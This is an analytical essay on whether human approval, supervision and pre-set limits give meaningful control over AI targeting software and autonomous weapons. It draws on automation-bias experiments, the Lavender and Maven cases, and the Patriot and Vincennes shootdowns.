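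West Point teaches every cadet about AI, but the study cannot show that this training explains the cadets' results, because cadets differ from civilians in many other ways and took the test three years later. Its finding on algorithm aversion is weaker still. The study reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, but the calculation uses 516 trials for the cadets, which is close to the total number of easy images on which they would have received any AI advice. It therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct answer and the cadet kept it, which is not aversion.

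In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found far more deference in simulated drone strikes. Participants saw eight images for about two thirds of a second each, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave a random opinion, and participants answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile.

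The first experiment had 135 participants, and the second had 423, recruited online. The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, but when it disagreed with them, they reversed their identification in 58 percent of cases in the first experiment and 67 percent in the second. Their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent in the first experiment and from 65 to 41 percent in the second.

These participants were not soldiers, and the task looked nothing like real targeting. They were only about 55 percent confident in their first answers and could not find out that the robot was guessing, so deferring to it was not especially foolish. The experiment is best understood as a test of approval without independent information, and under those conditions the machine more or less makes the decision.

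Even experts who can see the evidence do not always catch a wrong suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

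The run of correct suggestions may have been part of the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Better software will make fewer mistakes, but the person approving its output may catch a smaller share of them.

An Australian experiment found no such effect. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues showed filmed encounters to 81 officer trainees in 2024 and asked them whether to shoot the person who appeared. Some clips carried labels like those recognition software produces, and some labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels significantly changed the trainees' decisions, even in a second group that saw blurred film. That group had only 27 members, so the experiment could easily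 have missed a moderate effect. The trainees could also watch the person raise a rifle or a camera, whereas an officer checking a name on a list has nothing comparable to look at.

The most relevant participants so far are Israeli military personnel. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a military targeting system for *Black Box Warfare* (2026). The abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky reports that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but stresses that this is a single study with clear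 limitations.

This is good evidence against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer suggests. But the experiments compared trust in human and software recommendations, not how many wrong targets people catch. Someone who approves 70 of 100 recommendations from a human and 60 of 100 from software might miss most of the errors in both. The participants also knew researchers were studying them, and probably did not have hundreds more targets waiting.

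Together, the experiments suggest that people tend to ignore a machine when they can plainly see the answer, and to defer to it when they can't or when it has been right many times. Fatigue may make things worse. In a 2025 experiment on detecting undersea threats (*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*), participants became more confident in their false alarms when they were tired, and automatic cues did not improve their performance even when they were alert.

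Language models add a further problem because they can write the argument for a target as well as flag it. Most of the direct evidence comes from medicine. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using a language model for diagnosis showed significant automation bias when the model was wrong. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that agents built on such models take over initiative and interpretation, which earlier recognition tools and automatic alerts left to people. An officer who reads a fluent summary may not know that a contradictory report existed. A former official told Washington Technology (*The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*, 2026) that the Pentagon, in its hurry to deploy these tools, may not have set up any way to monitor how they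 affect users.

### Lavender

Lavender is Israeli software that searches intelligence data for suspected militants. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call that the Israeli military had relied on it heavily in Gaza. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. *Testing the Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2026) repeats the best-known figures. Lavender's list contained 37,000 targets, some soldiers had only 20 seconds to validate one, and the reported error rate was about 10 percent.

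The Israeli military acknowledged that Lavender exists but called the figures "baseless in fact". According to The Cove, the military described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources that helps human analysts rather than replacing them. *JUSTICE*, a legal journal, states that the military has procedures to encourage critical use of such systems.

Citing a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, Kahn and colleagues think the original claim that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike was probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept under Israel's rules of engagement.

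If that is right, the people who approved individual targets had more time than the first reports suggested, but the most important decision may have been made by whoever set the required confidence level. That level determines how many people end up on the list and roughly how many of them are there by mistake. Lowering it could add thousands of names without any reviewer changing how they work. A policy that requires approval of each target does not cover how the level is set.

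Records of how long reviewers took and how many proposals they rejected would settle much of the dispute. Without them, the 20-second figure is a serious allegation from anonymous insiders rather than a measurement.

### Strikes in Iran and Somalia

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Maven, the American targeting software, had recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry.

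*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account of that inquiry. The reported causes included flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI. The summary's headline names AI alone as the cause, which goes further than these findings.

Petraeus may well be right, but a human decision is a safeguard only if the person has better information than the software. If everyone was looking at the same outdated images, a longer review might not have saved the school. Someone would have needed a recent photograph or a source in the town, and a reason to look for one.

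Targeting software also reduces the number of people who examine a target. Kahn and colleagues report that an American unit using Maven needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many of those 2,000 were presumably doing work that software does better, but some might have noticed that a building's use had changed.

The American military's first experiments with Maven do not show a humanitarian benefit either. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm from strikes in Somalia rose after the military introduced the software. The software may not have caused the increase, since the number and kind of strikes may have changed at the same time. Still, the finding is evidence against confident claims that AI had already made those strikes safer.

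### Why targeting software escapes the rules

Lavender and Maven would fall outside most proposed rules on autonomous weapons, even if their users approved every suggestion within a second, because the software only suggests targets. A missile fired at a suggested target isn't autonomous either, because an officer formally selected the target. Under the American directive, such a strike would not need senior review, and the directive's standard of human judgment does not specify how carefully anyone must check the target.

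Under the GGE's provisional text of May 2025, as Kahn and colleagues quote it, states were to take measures against automation bias. But the text was about autonomous weapons, so it would not have applied to software whose users approve every target, even though automation bias is arguably a greater danger there.

One reason to leave targeting software out is that the same program may also translate documents, plan routes and draw maps, and a definition broad enough to include it might catch an ordinary database. Another is that the law of armed conflict still binds the people who approve and carry out a strike. States party to Additional Protocol I must also review new weapons and methods of warfare under its Article 36, from which the campaign group takes its name. According to The Cove, lawyers are still debating whether targeting software needs a new review each time its developers retrain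 or replace the underlying model.

Shereshevsky raises the concern that targeting software could greatly increase destruction even if every target were lawful and an attentive officer approved each one. The law permits armies to attack every lawful target but doesn't require it, and until recently they could not identify enough targets to try. A human-led process might identify 100 in a year, while software could produce 50 a day. Shereshevsky presents this as theoretical analysis, not an empirical finding, and leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would show much restraint without the software.

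### The arithmetic of review

An illustrative calculation, with invented numbers, shows how errors and review time add up:

wrong strikes = proposals × error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, 10 percent of them are wrong, and reviewers catch 20 percent of the errors. If the army strikes every target the reviewers approve, it makes 80 wrong strikes (1,000 × 0.10 × 0.80). Reviewing the list takes about 5.6 hours at 20 seconds per target and 167 hours at 10 minutes per target. The table compares this case with two others.

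| Illustrative case | Proposals | Error rate | Errors caught | Wrong strikes | Review at 20 seconds each | Review at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 10% | 20% | 80 | 5.6 hours | 167 hours |
| Better reviewers | 1,000 | 10% | 60% | 40 | 5.6 hours | 167 hours |
| Better software, more targets | 3,000 | 5% | 20% | 120 | 16.7 hours | 500 hours |

In the last case, the software is wrong half as often, but wrong strikes rise by half because the army uses it to attack three times as many targets. An official could still truthfully say that the error rate had fallen. The formula leaves out correct proposals that reviewers reject by mistake. These matter to an army, which helps explain why it might not want its reviewers to be too strict.

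A careful 10-minute review of each of the 37,000 targets reportedly on Lavender's list would take about 6,200 hours, which 30 people working eight-hour days could finish in under four weeks. If reviewers did spend only 20 seconds on each target, a lack of working hours doesn't fully explain why. However, skilled analysts may be scarce, and someone has to check each target again shortly before a strike because people move.

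Even ten minutes would be of little use to a reviewer who could examine only the software's output. The share of errors that reviewers catch depends on what evidence they have as well as how much time they have, and nobody outside the militaries concerned knows what that share is in practice.

### Blame without control

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons would create a responsibility gap. If such a weapon does what would otherwise be a war crime, it may be unfair to blame the programmers, who could not predict what it would do, or the commander, who did not control its actions. Punishing the machine would make no sense either. Sparrow concluded that using these weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death.

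Having a particular person authorise each strike may only appear to close the gap, because that person can be blamed for the failure of a system they had little control over. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studies automation and society, calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the nearest human operator takes the blame when an automated system fails, and the technology and the organisation behind it mostly escape blame.

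This description would fit well an officer who has 20 seconds to decide, no independent evidence and a commander who expects hundreds of approvals. The officer's approval makes the strike look like a human decision and lets others blame the officer if it goes wrong, but it may have little effect on which targets the army attacks.

One reply is that the officer could have refused. Soldiers must refuse plainly unlawful orders, and a computer's suggestion has less authority than an order. This reply works if the officer had grounds for suspicion and could refuse without punishment, but it is much less persuasive if the wrong target looked exactly like the right ones on the screen.

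Another option is to hold superiors responsible for the conditions of the review. The Cove points to Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I, which deal with commanders' duty to prevent and act on breaches by their subordinates. Whoever decided how long reviewers would have and what confidence score was enough usually had more control over the outcome than the reviewers did. But these rules concern breaches, and a reviewer's honest mistake may not be one, so 80 honest mistakes could leave nobody legally at fault. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition would at least expose this problem beforehand, because it requires one person both to understand the system and to accept responsibility for it.

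In 2016 the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller rejected Sparrow's starting point, arguing that the crucial question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, not whether someone is to blame for each death. Societies accept, for example, that some well-built bridges will fail and no one will be to blame. The comparison fits weapons that protect the people around them better than it fits targeting software, because the people who use a bridge benefit from it, while civilians near a target usually bear the risk for someone else's benefit.

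The best answer to Elish is probably to assign responsibility for particular choices before a strike. The officer who approves the target would answer for ignoring available evidence, and the commander who set the pace would answer for making proper review impossible. This wouldn't remove every gap, but it would make the crumple zone less attractive to the people who design it.

### Remedies for weak approval

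Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer has some of the best experimental support. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI systems that look for security flaws in code, summarises research showing that this reduces over-reliance. But the evidence comes from settings with lower stakes, and one of the experiments that Holbrook and colleagues cite was about planning healthy meals. In their own study, participants committed to an answer first and still reversed it most of the time when the robot disagreed. Deciding first probably helps only people who have something to base the decision on. It may not be possible in targeting, because people often first learn of a target from the software.

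According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the whole task alone. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested two ways of presenting a language model's analysis to people who were predicting incomes and repeat offending. Neither significantly changed how often people followed wrong predictions. In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information removed participants' reluctance to rely on software. Whether that is helpful or dangerous depends on whether the software is right. An explanation that links to the original photograph and its date would be more useful than a fluent paragraph, because a reviewer could check it quickly.

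Warnings can help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that a warning made people less likely to adopt the AI's errors in a task involving tissue samples. But people in the drone experiments deferred to the robot even though it told them it could make mistakes, so a general disclaimer is not always enough.

The evidence that training helps is encouraging but indirect. Cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians, and experienced radiologists less often than beginners, but these groups were not randomly assigned and may have differed in other ways. Even the most experienced radiologists were often misled. Training should include realistic software errors, since a course in which the software is always right might teach people to stop checking.

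Independent checks are promising but have had little direct testing. The Cove proposes a second approver for high-risk strikes and a set of questions for the legal officer, the first of which is whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful. In the illustrative calculation, a second reviewer who also caught 20 percent of the errors that reached them would reduce wrong strikes from 80 to 64. The benefit would be smaller if both reviewers looked at the same screen, because they would tend to miss the same errors.

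The same caution applies to automated checks. After the Minab strike, United States Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and used more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Software could be very good at spotting an old photograph, but a second program that reads the same outdated database as the first will confirm the mistake.

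There is even less evidence that forced delays help in targeting. Holbrook and colleagues suggest giving people time to deliberate before they receive the machine's advice, a sensible hypothesis that their experiments did not test. A delay is most useful if the reviewer can get new information in the meantime, but it also has a disadvantage when the target is moving.

No experiment has measured the effect of limiting the number of targets either, but simple arithmetic strongly supports a limit. Halving the number of proposals halves the wrong strikes if nothing else changes, and it gives the same reviewers twice as long for each proposal. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, an Israeli lawyer, have considered related limits, such as allowing software-assisted strikes only against high-value targets or presuming a strike illegal if expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed number. They acknowledge that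 "high-value" would be hard to define and that an enemy might respond by moving more of its forces among civilians.

Commanders would find a cap hardest to accept when it mattered most. The former official who spoke to Washington Technology said that about two weeks into any conflict, an army exhausts its prepared list and starts demanding new targets. A cap that commanders could lift then would do very little, so governments would have to set it before the war and make someone outside the targeting staff responsible for changing it.

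## Can a supervisor stop the weapon in time?

Whether supervision amounts to control depends first on how much time the supervisor has. An officer who must approve each target can prevent an attack by withholding approval, but a supervised weapon attacks unless someone stops it, so reacting too late has the same effect as agreeing to the attack.

### The time budget

Six steps have to fit into the time before impact if a supervisor is to stop a wrong attack:

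1. A sensor detects the object and software classifies it.
2. The supervisor notices that the weapon is about to attack.
3. The supervisor works out what the object really is.
4. The supervisor decides whether to intervene.
5. The command to stop reaches the weapon.
6. The command takes effect before the weapon hits anything.

Suppose a ship's radar picks up a missile 25 kilometres away, flying at 700 metres a second, or about twice the speed of sound. The missile will arrive in about 36 seconds. If the ship's computer and interceptor need 20 seconds to track the missile, launch and meet it, the supervisor has about 16 seconds to decide. A supervisor who needs 8 seconds to check each missile has just enough time for two. Checking three would take 24 seconds, so the ship would have to fire at one of them unchecked or risk being hit.

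Earlier detection gives the supervisor much more time. If the radar detected the same missile at 50 kilometres, the supervisor would have about 51 seconds, enough for six checks. But a missile that flies just above the sea stays below the horizon until it is close, so a better radar cannot always provide this extra time.

The speed of the target matters just as much. A propeller-driven attack drone flying at 50 metres a second would take more than eight minutes to cover 25 kilometres. The speed of missiles therefore doesn't justify a navy firing at such drones without human approval, although the arrival of dozens of drones at once might.

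The budget also assumes that the command to stop gets through, which jamming may prevent.

### How many weapons can one person supervise?

Researchers in robotics call the number of machines that one person can operate at once "fan-out". Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), related it to how long a robot can manage alone and how much of the operator's time it needs. A common version of the formula is:

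fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine keeps performing acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator must then spend on it. If each drone has a neglect time of 60 seconds and an interaction time of 15 seconds, one person can operate five drones (60 ÷ 15 + 1). While one drone flies alone for 60 seconds, the operator spends 15 seconds on each of the other four, then returns to the first just as it needs attention again.

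The formula unrealistically assumes that each drone gets attention the moment it needs it and that the operator always knows which drone to turn to. In practice, drones have to wait their turn, and the operator needs time to remember what each one was doing. Sometimes the operator doesn't notice that a drone needs help.

In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) added these delays to the model and compared the results in a simulation. The predicted number of drones per operator fell by up to 67 percent, mainly because operators lost track of the situation. It still fell by 36 percent in a highly automated system where operators dealt only with exceptions. The 36 percent figure is more relevant to weapons, because a supervisor who steps in only when something looks wrong is also dealing only with exceptions.

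A simple way to include waiting time is to add it to the interaction time. If each drone in the example waits an average of 15 seconds, fan-out drops from five to three (60 ÷ 30 + 1). Unexpected problems can cause further delays. If one of five drones malfunctions and takes a minute of the operator's time instead of 15 seconds, the other four all get attention 45 seconds late.

Neglect time also depends on what counts as acceptable performance. A drone searching for vehicles may fly safely for several minutes without help, but once it finds one, a supervisor may need to check it within seconds. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise that one person can fly 20 drones even if that person could not supervise 20 attacks at once.

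Lack of time to check targets is a serious problem with swarms, groups of drones that coordinate their movements, because the drones tend to find targets together. Suppose ten drones find a convoy, and each will attack after 30 seconds unless the operator stops it. An operator who needs 15 seconds per target can check only two. The other eight drones attack unchecked, even if the operator easily supervised all ten while they were searching.

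Recent experiments have started to measure what operators lose as the number of drones grows. In *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response To Understand Situational Awareness*, researchers asked pilots where their drones were, timed how long they took to look at the right place, and recorded specific ways their awareness deteriorated. This is useful evidence about keeping track of drones, but a pilot who knows where every drone is may still not know what each is about to hit. The experiment did not test whether pilots would stop a wrong attack.

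Swarm software can reduce the operator's work by letting one command move the whole group. But examining a target still takes as long as before, and operators who leave more to the software may lose track of what it is doing. Limiting how many drones may attack within the same minute would therefore address the problem more directly than limiting how many drones one person may fly.

### Little practice for the hardest moments

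In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem that applies to almost any supervised machine. Engineers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to a human operator. The operator has to step in when something unusual happens, which is when the job is hardest, but gets little practice because the machine handles the ordinary cases. Bainbridge also noted that people are bad at watching for rare events, however motivated they are.

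John Hawley, a United States Army psychologist, saw both problems during more than 35 years of work on the Patriot air defence system. In 2004 a general asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) answers that expecting people to stay vigilant for so long is unrealistic. When the crisis comes, crews must first work out what is happening, which uses up the time they need to decide.

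More automation can also mean that crews need more training, because to overrule the software sensibly they have to know how it classifies objects and when it goes wrong. Simulators help with routine skills, but it is hard to train crews for the extreme situations in which they will need to intervene. Long periods without errors also make crews complacent, which fits the experiments on automation bias.

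Patriot crews were supposed to maintain "positive human control", but Hawley says nobody ever clearly defined the requirement. In practice, officials considered it met if there was "a warm body at the system's control station", even though an operator with a working stop button may not be able to tell when to press it.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot can shoot down aircraft and missiles in two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it.

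Engineers adapted the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, among aircraft. When the Army introduced it in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. Crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, apparently with success, and the Army came to rely on it. Hawley warned officials about this reliance in 1992, without effect.

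During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired.

According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), several separate failures contributed to the Tornado's loss:

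- The aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had a fault that its crew did not know about.
- The Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad, because they covered missiles from all over the world instead of those that Iraq was likely to have.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace.
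- Instructors had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

The board of inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified the jet. So the crew had time to avoid the mistake, but had learned not to wait. United States Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

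The British inquiry describes a crew that decided to launch, so this was not a clear case of a supervisor failing to stop an automatic weapon. It is better evidence that extra seconds do little to help people who have no independent information. The crew had almost four times as long as the supervisor in the 16-second example, but most of what they knew came from the same system that had made the mistake.

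The second shootdown was more directly a failure of supervision. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted to be able to check before a battery fired, so they kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, which prevented them from firing. On 2 April, according to Hawley, electromagnetic interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no missile, locked on to a Navy F/A-18 instead, and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

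The officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The standby arrangement gave the officer control over the launch, but the officer misunderstood what that control did. A rule requiring "the ability to intervene" would not have prevented the attack, because the officer had that ability and set off the attack by using it.

Accounts differ over who was at fault. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that investigators found soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. Hawley maintains that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Both could be true if the training had departed from the written procedures. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight, which Hawley considered unfair hindsight. Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed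 Navy Jet* that Central Command eventually decided against any disciplinary action.

The Patriot performed very well against real missiles. Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at areas the Patriots were defending, and the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged eight of the interceptions successful and the ninth probably so. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths.

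But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so the software led to a mistaken shootdown on only about one flight in 20,000. Because there were only nine real missiles, those two mistakes still made up almost a fifth of all engagements (2 of 11). When real threats are this rare, a high share of alarms will be false even if the software is very accurate. A crew that has learned to trust the software because it is nearly always right about aircraft will therefore trust it too much when it reports a missile.

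### The Vincennes in 1988

The crew of the USS Vincennes made almost the opposite mistake by misreading correct data from their Aegis system. Although Captain Will Rogers ordered the shot himself, the case is relevant to supervision because the ship's recordings show how the crew used up their time. The table follows the timeline in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

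| Time (GMT) | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:47 | Radar detects the airliner about 87 kilometres away |
| 06:50 | Crew members report it as an Iranian F-14 fighter, and the captain learns of a possible threat |
| 06:51 | The ship announces that it will fire at 37 kilometres unless the aircraft turns away |
| 06:52 | The aircraft reaches 37 kilometres, but the captain holds fire |
| About 06:53:45 | Reports to the captain begin to give a falling altitude, although the aircraft is climbing |
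| 06:54:05 | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | The first missile leaves the ship |
| 06:54:43 | It hits the airliner, killing everyone on board, about 290 people |

The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, much longer than a 16-second window. During that time, the ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats and turning hard at high speed, and one of its guns had jammed. The aircraft did not answer the ship's repeated radio warnings.

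The design of the equipment contributed to the mistake. To read an aircraft's transponder, the operator had to point the system at an area and move that area by hand to follow the aircraft. Investigators think the operator left the area over the airport for about 90 seconds and picked up a military signal from another aircraft on the ground. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude, so he relied on what his crew told him.

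Once the crew believed they were facing an F-14, at least one operator seems to have fitted new information to that belief. Medical experts called this "scenario fulfillment". An officer stood up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge the warning. The captain of the USS Sides, another American ship nearby, judged that the same aircraft was not a threat, partly because of how far from the Sides it would pass.

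Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, who led Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it settled the decision, because the aircraft was approaching, had not answered and could have attacked from its true altitude. The investigators thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from Aegis.

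Supporters of automation can reasonably cite this as a case where the machine's data were better than the people's judgment. But Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, and American crews in the Gulf had standing instructions to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Even with correct data, an automatic mode that followed that label might also have fired, possibly sooner.

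Waiting can also be fatal. In 1987 the captain of the USS Stark decided not to engage an Iraqi aircraft, which then attacked the ship and killed sailors. The officers aboard the Vincennes had that attack in mind a year later.

### What changed afterwards

The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had announced psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to their displays. The investigators had recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and a way to make the transponder reader follow a selected aircraft automatically. They also wanted crews to practise telling airliners from attackers, for example in missile exercises where some target drones flew like commercial aircraft.

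The Navy also began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. According to Johnston and Paris, experiments showed that several kinds of training improved performance, including exposure to stress and practice in critical thinking. This suggests that better preparation can reduce such errors, although it is hard to test whether it would have prevented this one.

Changes to the Patriot were more drastic at first. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless an Air Force controller specifically approved. This made another mistake less likely, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get approval. Hawley thinks the decision effectively took the Patriot out of the war. Fortunately, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

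The Army added oversight of firing decisions and began teaching crews that the system can be wrong and how to question its classifications. However, by Hawley's account, it did not substantially lengthen the training, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, crews kept making similar mistakes when events did not follow the script. The Army may have improved on this since 2017, but the problem had already persisted through a widely publicised disaster and several official inquiries.

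Naval crews still make such mistakes too. The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024 (Fabey, *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*). Both aviators ejected safely. The incident shows that decades of experience with naval air defence have not eliminated the risk, though it does not by itself show that automation was to blame.

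### Missile defence and attack

Hawley still does not want to abolish automatic air defence. If an enemy fires many ballistic missiles at once, people who have to approve each shot will be overwhelmed, and supervisors who interfere too often could let missiles through. Singapore made a similar point about air defence at the GGE.

Supervision can work in these conditions if the crew doesn't have to check every shot. A crew can decide in advance when to switch the weapon to automatic mode, keep friendly aircraft out of the area, and switch the weapon off when a helicopter needs to land. These decisions take minutes or hours, and people can make them well. A fixed site helps because the crew can learn what normally flies nearby. A distinctive target also helps, because few harmless things approach a ship at twice the speed of sound.

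But a weapon's defensive purpose is not enough to make it safe. The Patriot crews and the crew of the Vincennes believed they were defending themselves or others. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of operators in air defence, considers these cases alongside the destruction of two airliners by air defence missiles, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Iran in 2020. The danger arose largely because other aircraft were in the same airspace. The American directive would probably exempt a supervised Patriot guarding a base from senior review because of what it protects, regardless of how many airliners pass overhead. An exemption that also required clear airspace would fit the evidence better.

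The argument from speed mostly fails for weapons that search for targets. A ship under attack may sink if it waits too long to fire, but a drone that finds a truck can usually circle while a person checks the target. If the truck escapes, the army has only missed a chance to attack it. Except in cases such as a rocket launcher that is about to fire, most attacks leave time to ask for approval, so there is little reason to settle for supervision.

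Attacks are also harder to supervise than missile defence. A truck or a person may not be a military target, and the weapon keeps moving into places its supervisor doesn't know. Supervision may still work well when one person watches one drone over a reliable video link and has enough time to notice a child walking into view. That person becomes less likely to notice the child with each additional drone they have to watch.

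An army could make supervised attacks safer by reversing the default, so that a drone breaks off if its supervisor does not respond. But this would amount to requiring human approval, so armies that expect jamming will probably reject it and rely on the limits they set before launch.

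## Can limits set in advance replace a decision at the moment of attack?

Once jamming has cut a drone's radio link, nobody can approve its targets or call off its attack. People then control the drone only through the choices they made before it lost contact, and it will carry out those choices even if they no longer make sense.

### What a commander can choose before launch

Suppose scouts have seen enemy armour near a village, and a commander wants to send munitions that will find the vehicles by themselves. The commander can set four limits:

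- Target type: the munitions attack only what matches the profile of an armoured vehicle.
- Area: they search a wood and the track leading to it, but not the village.
- Duration: they stop searching after 20 minutes and dive into an empty field.
- Number of attacks: they make at most three strikes, even if they find more matches.

Limits on area and duration matter because a commander can learn a good deal about conditions in one wood for a 20-minute period, but not in a district for a day. The ICRC (2022) also suggested limiting the situations in which the weapons are used, for example to places without civilians. A commander can pick an empty place or keep civilians out with fences and guards, as CCW rules require for some landmines. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2019) warns that this can make civilians responsible for staying away.

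A commander needs to understand only the area where the weapon searches, which may be much smaller than its range. The Hornet, a loitering munition that Ukraine uses, can fly more than 200 kilometres, according to the defence intelligence company Janes (2026). If its recognition software stayed off until the munition reached a particular two-kilometre stretch of road, the commander would need to know who uses that stretch, but not who lives along the rest of the route.

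These limits make it possible for an officer to know what the weapon might hit, but the officer still has to check. An officer who draws a small box on a map without checking what is inside has limited the area of the attack but does not know what the munitions will hit.

### What a target profile matches

An autonomous weapon attacks whatever produces sensor readings that match its target profile. The profile may be a weight for a mine, a sound for a torpedo, or a shape in a camera image for a drone. Article 36 writes that the profile is "always only an approximation of intent". The more objects the weapon encounters, the more likely it is that one will match the profile without being an intended target.

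A stricter profile makes the software miss more real targets. If the software requires the complete outline of a tank, it will miss a tank under branches. Relaxing the requirement will let it detect that tank, but it may then also mistake a combine harvester for a tank.

A commander can easily understand a profile such as "heavier than 150 kilograms", but image recognition software derives its own rules from training pictures. It may mistake an object for the target even when a person would see no resemblance. Moyes (2019), writing for Article 36, would therefore prohibit weapons whose machine-learned profiles commanders do not really know.

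Requiring people to understand the software's rules would rule out a lot of useful software. Thorough testing might be an acceptable substitute if the tests include things that the weapon should leave alone. Moyes warns that if engineers test a heat-seeking weapon only on armoured vehicles, they may tell commanders that it attacks nothing else. Testing also has to keep up with changes to the software. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies train small models on small sets of images and retrain them quickly as the battlefield changes. Each retraining can change what the weapon mistakes for a target, so earlier test results may no longer apply.

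The type of target also affects how much the software has to work out. A tank is a military objective by nature, so correctly recognising one mostly settles whether it is a lawful target. The ICRC contrasts this with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then civilians again, with no change in its appearance.

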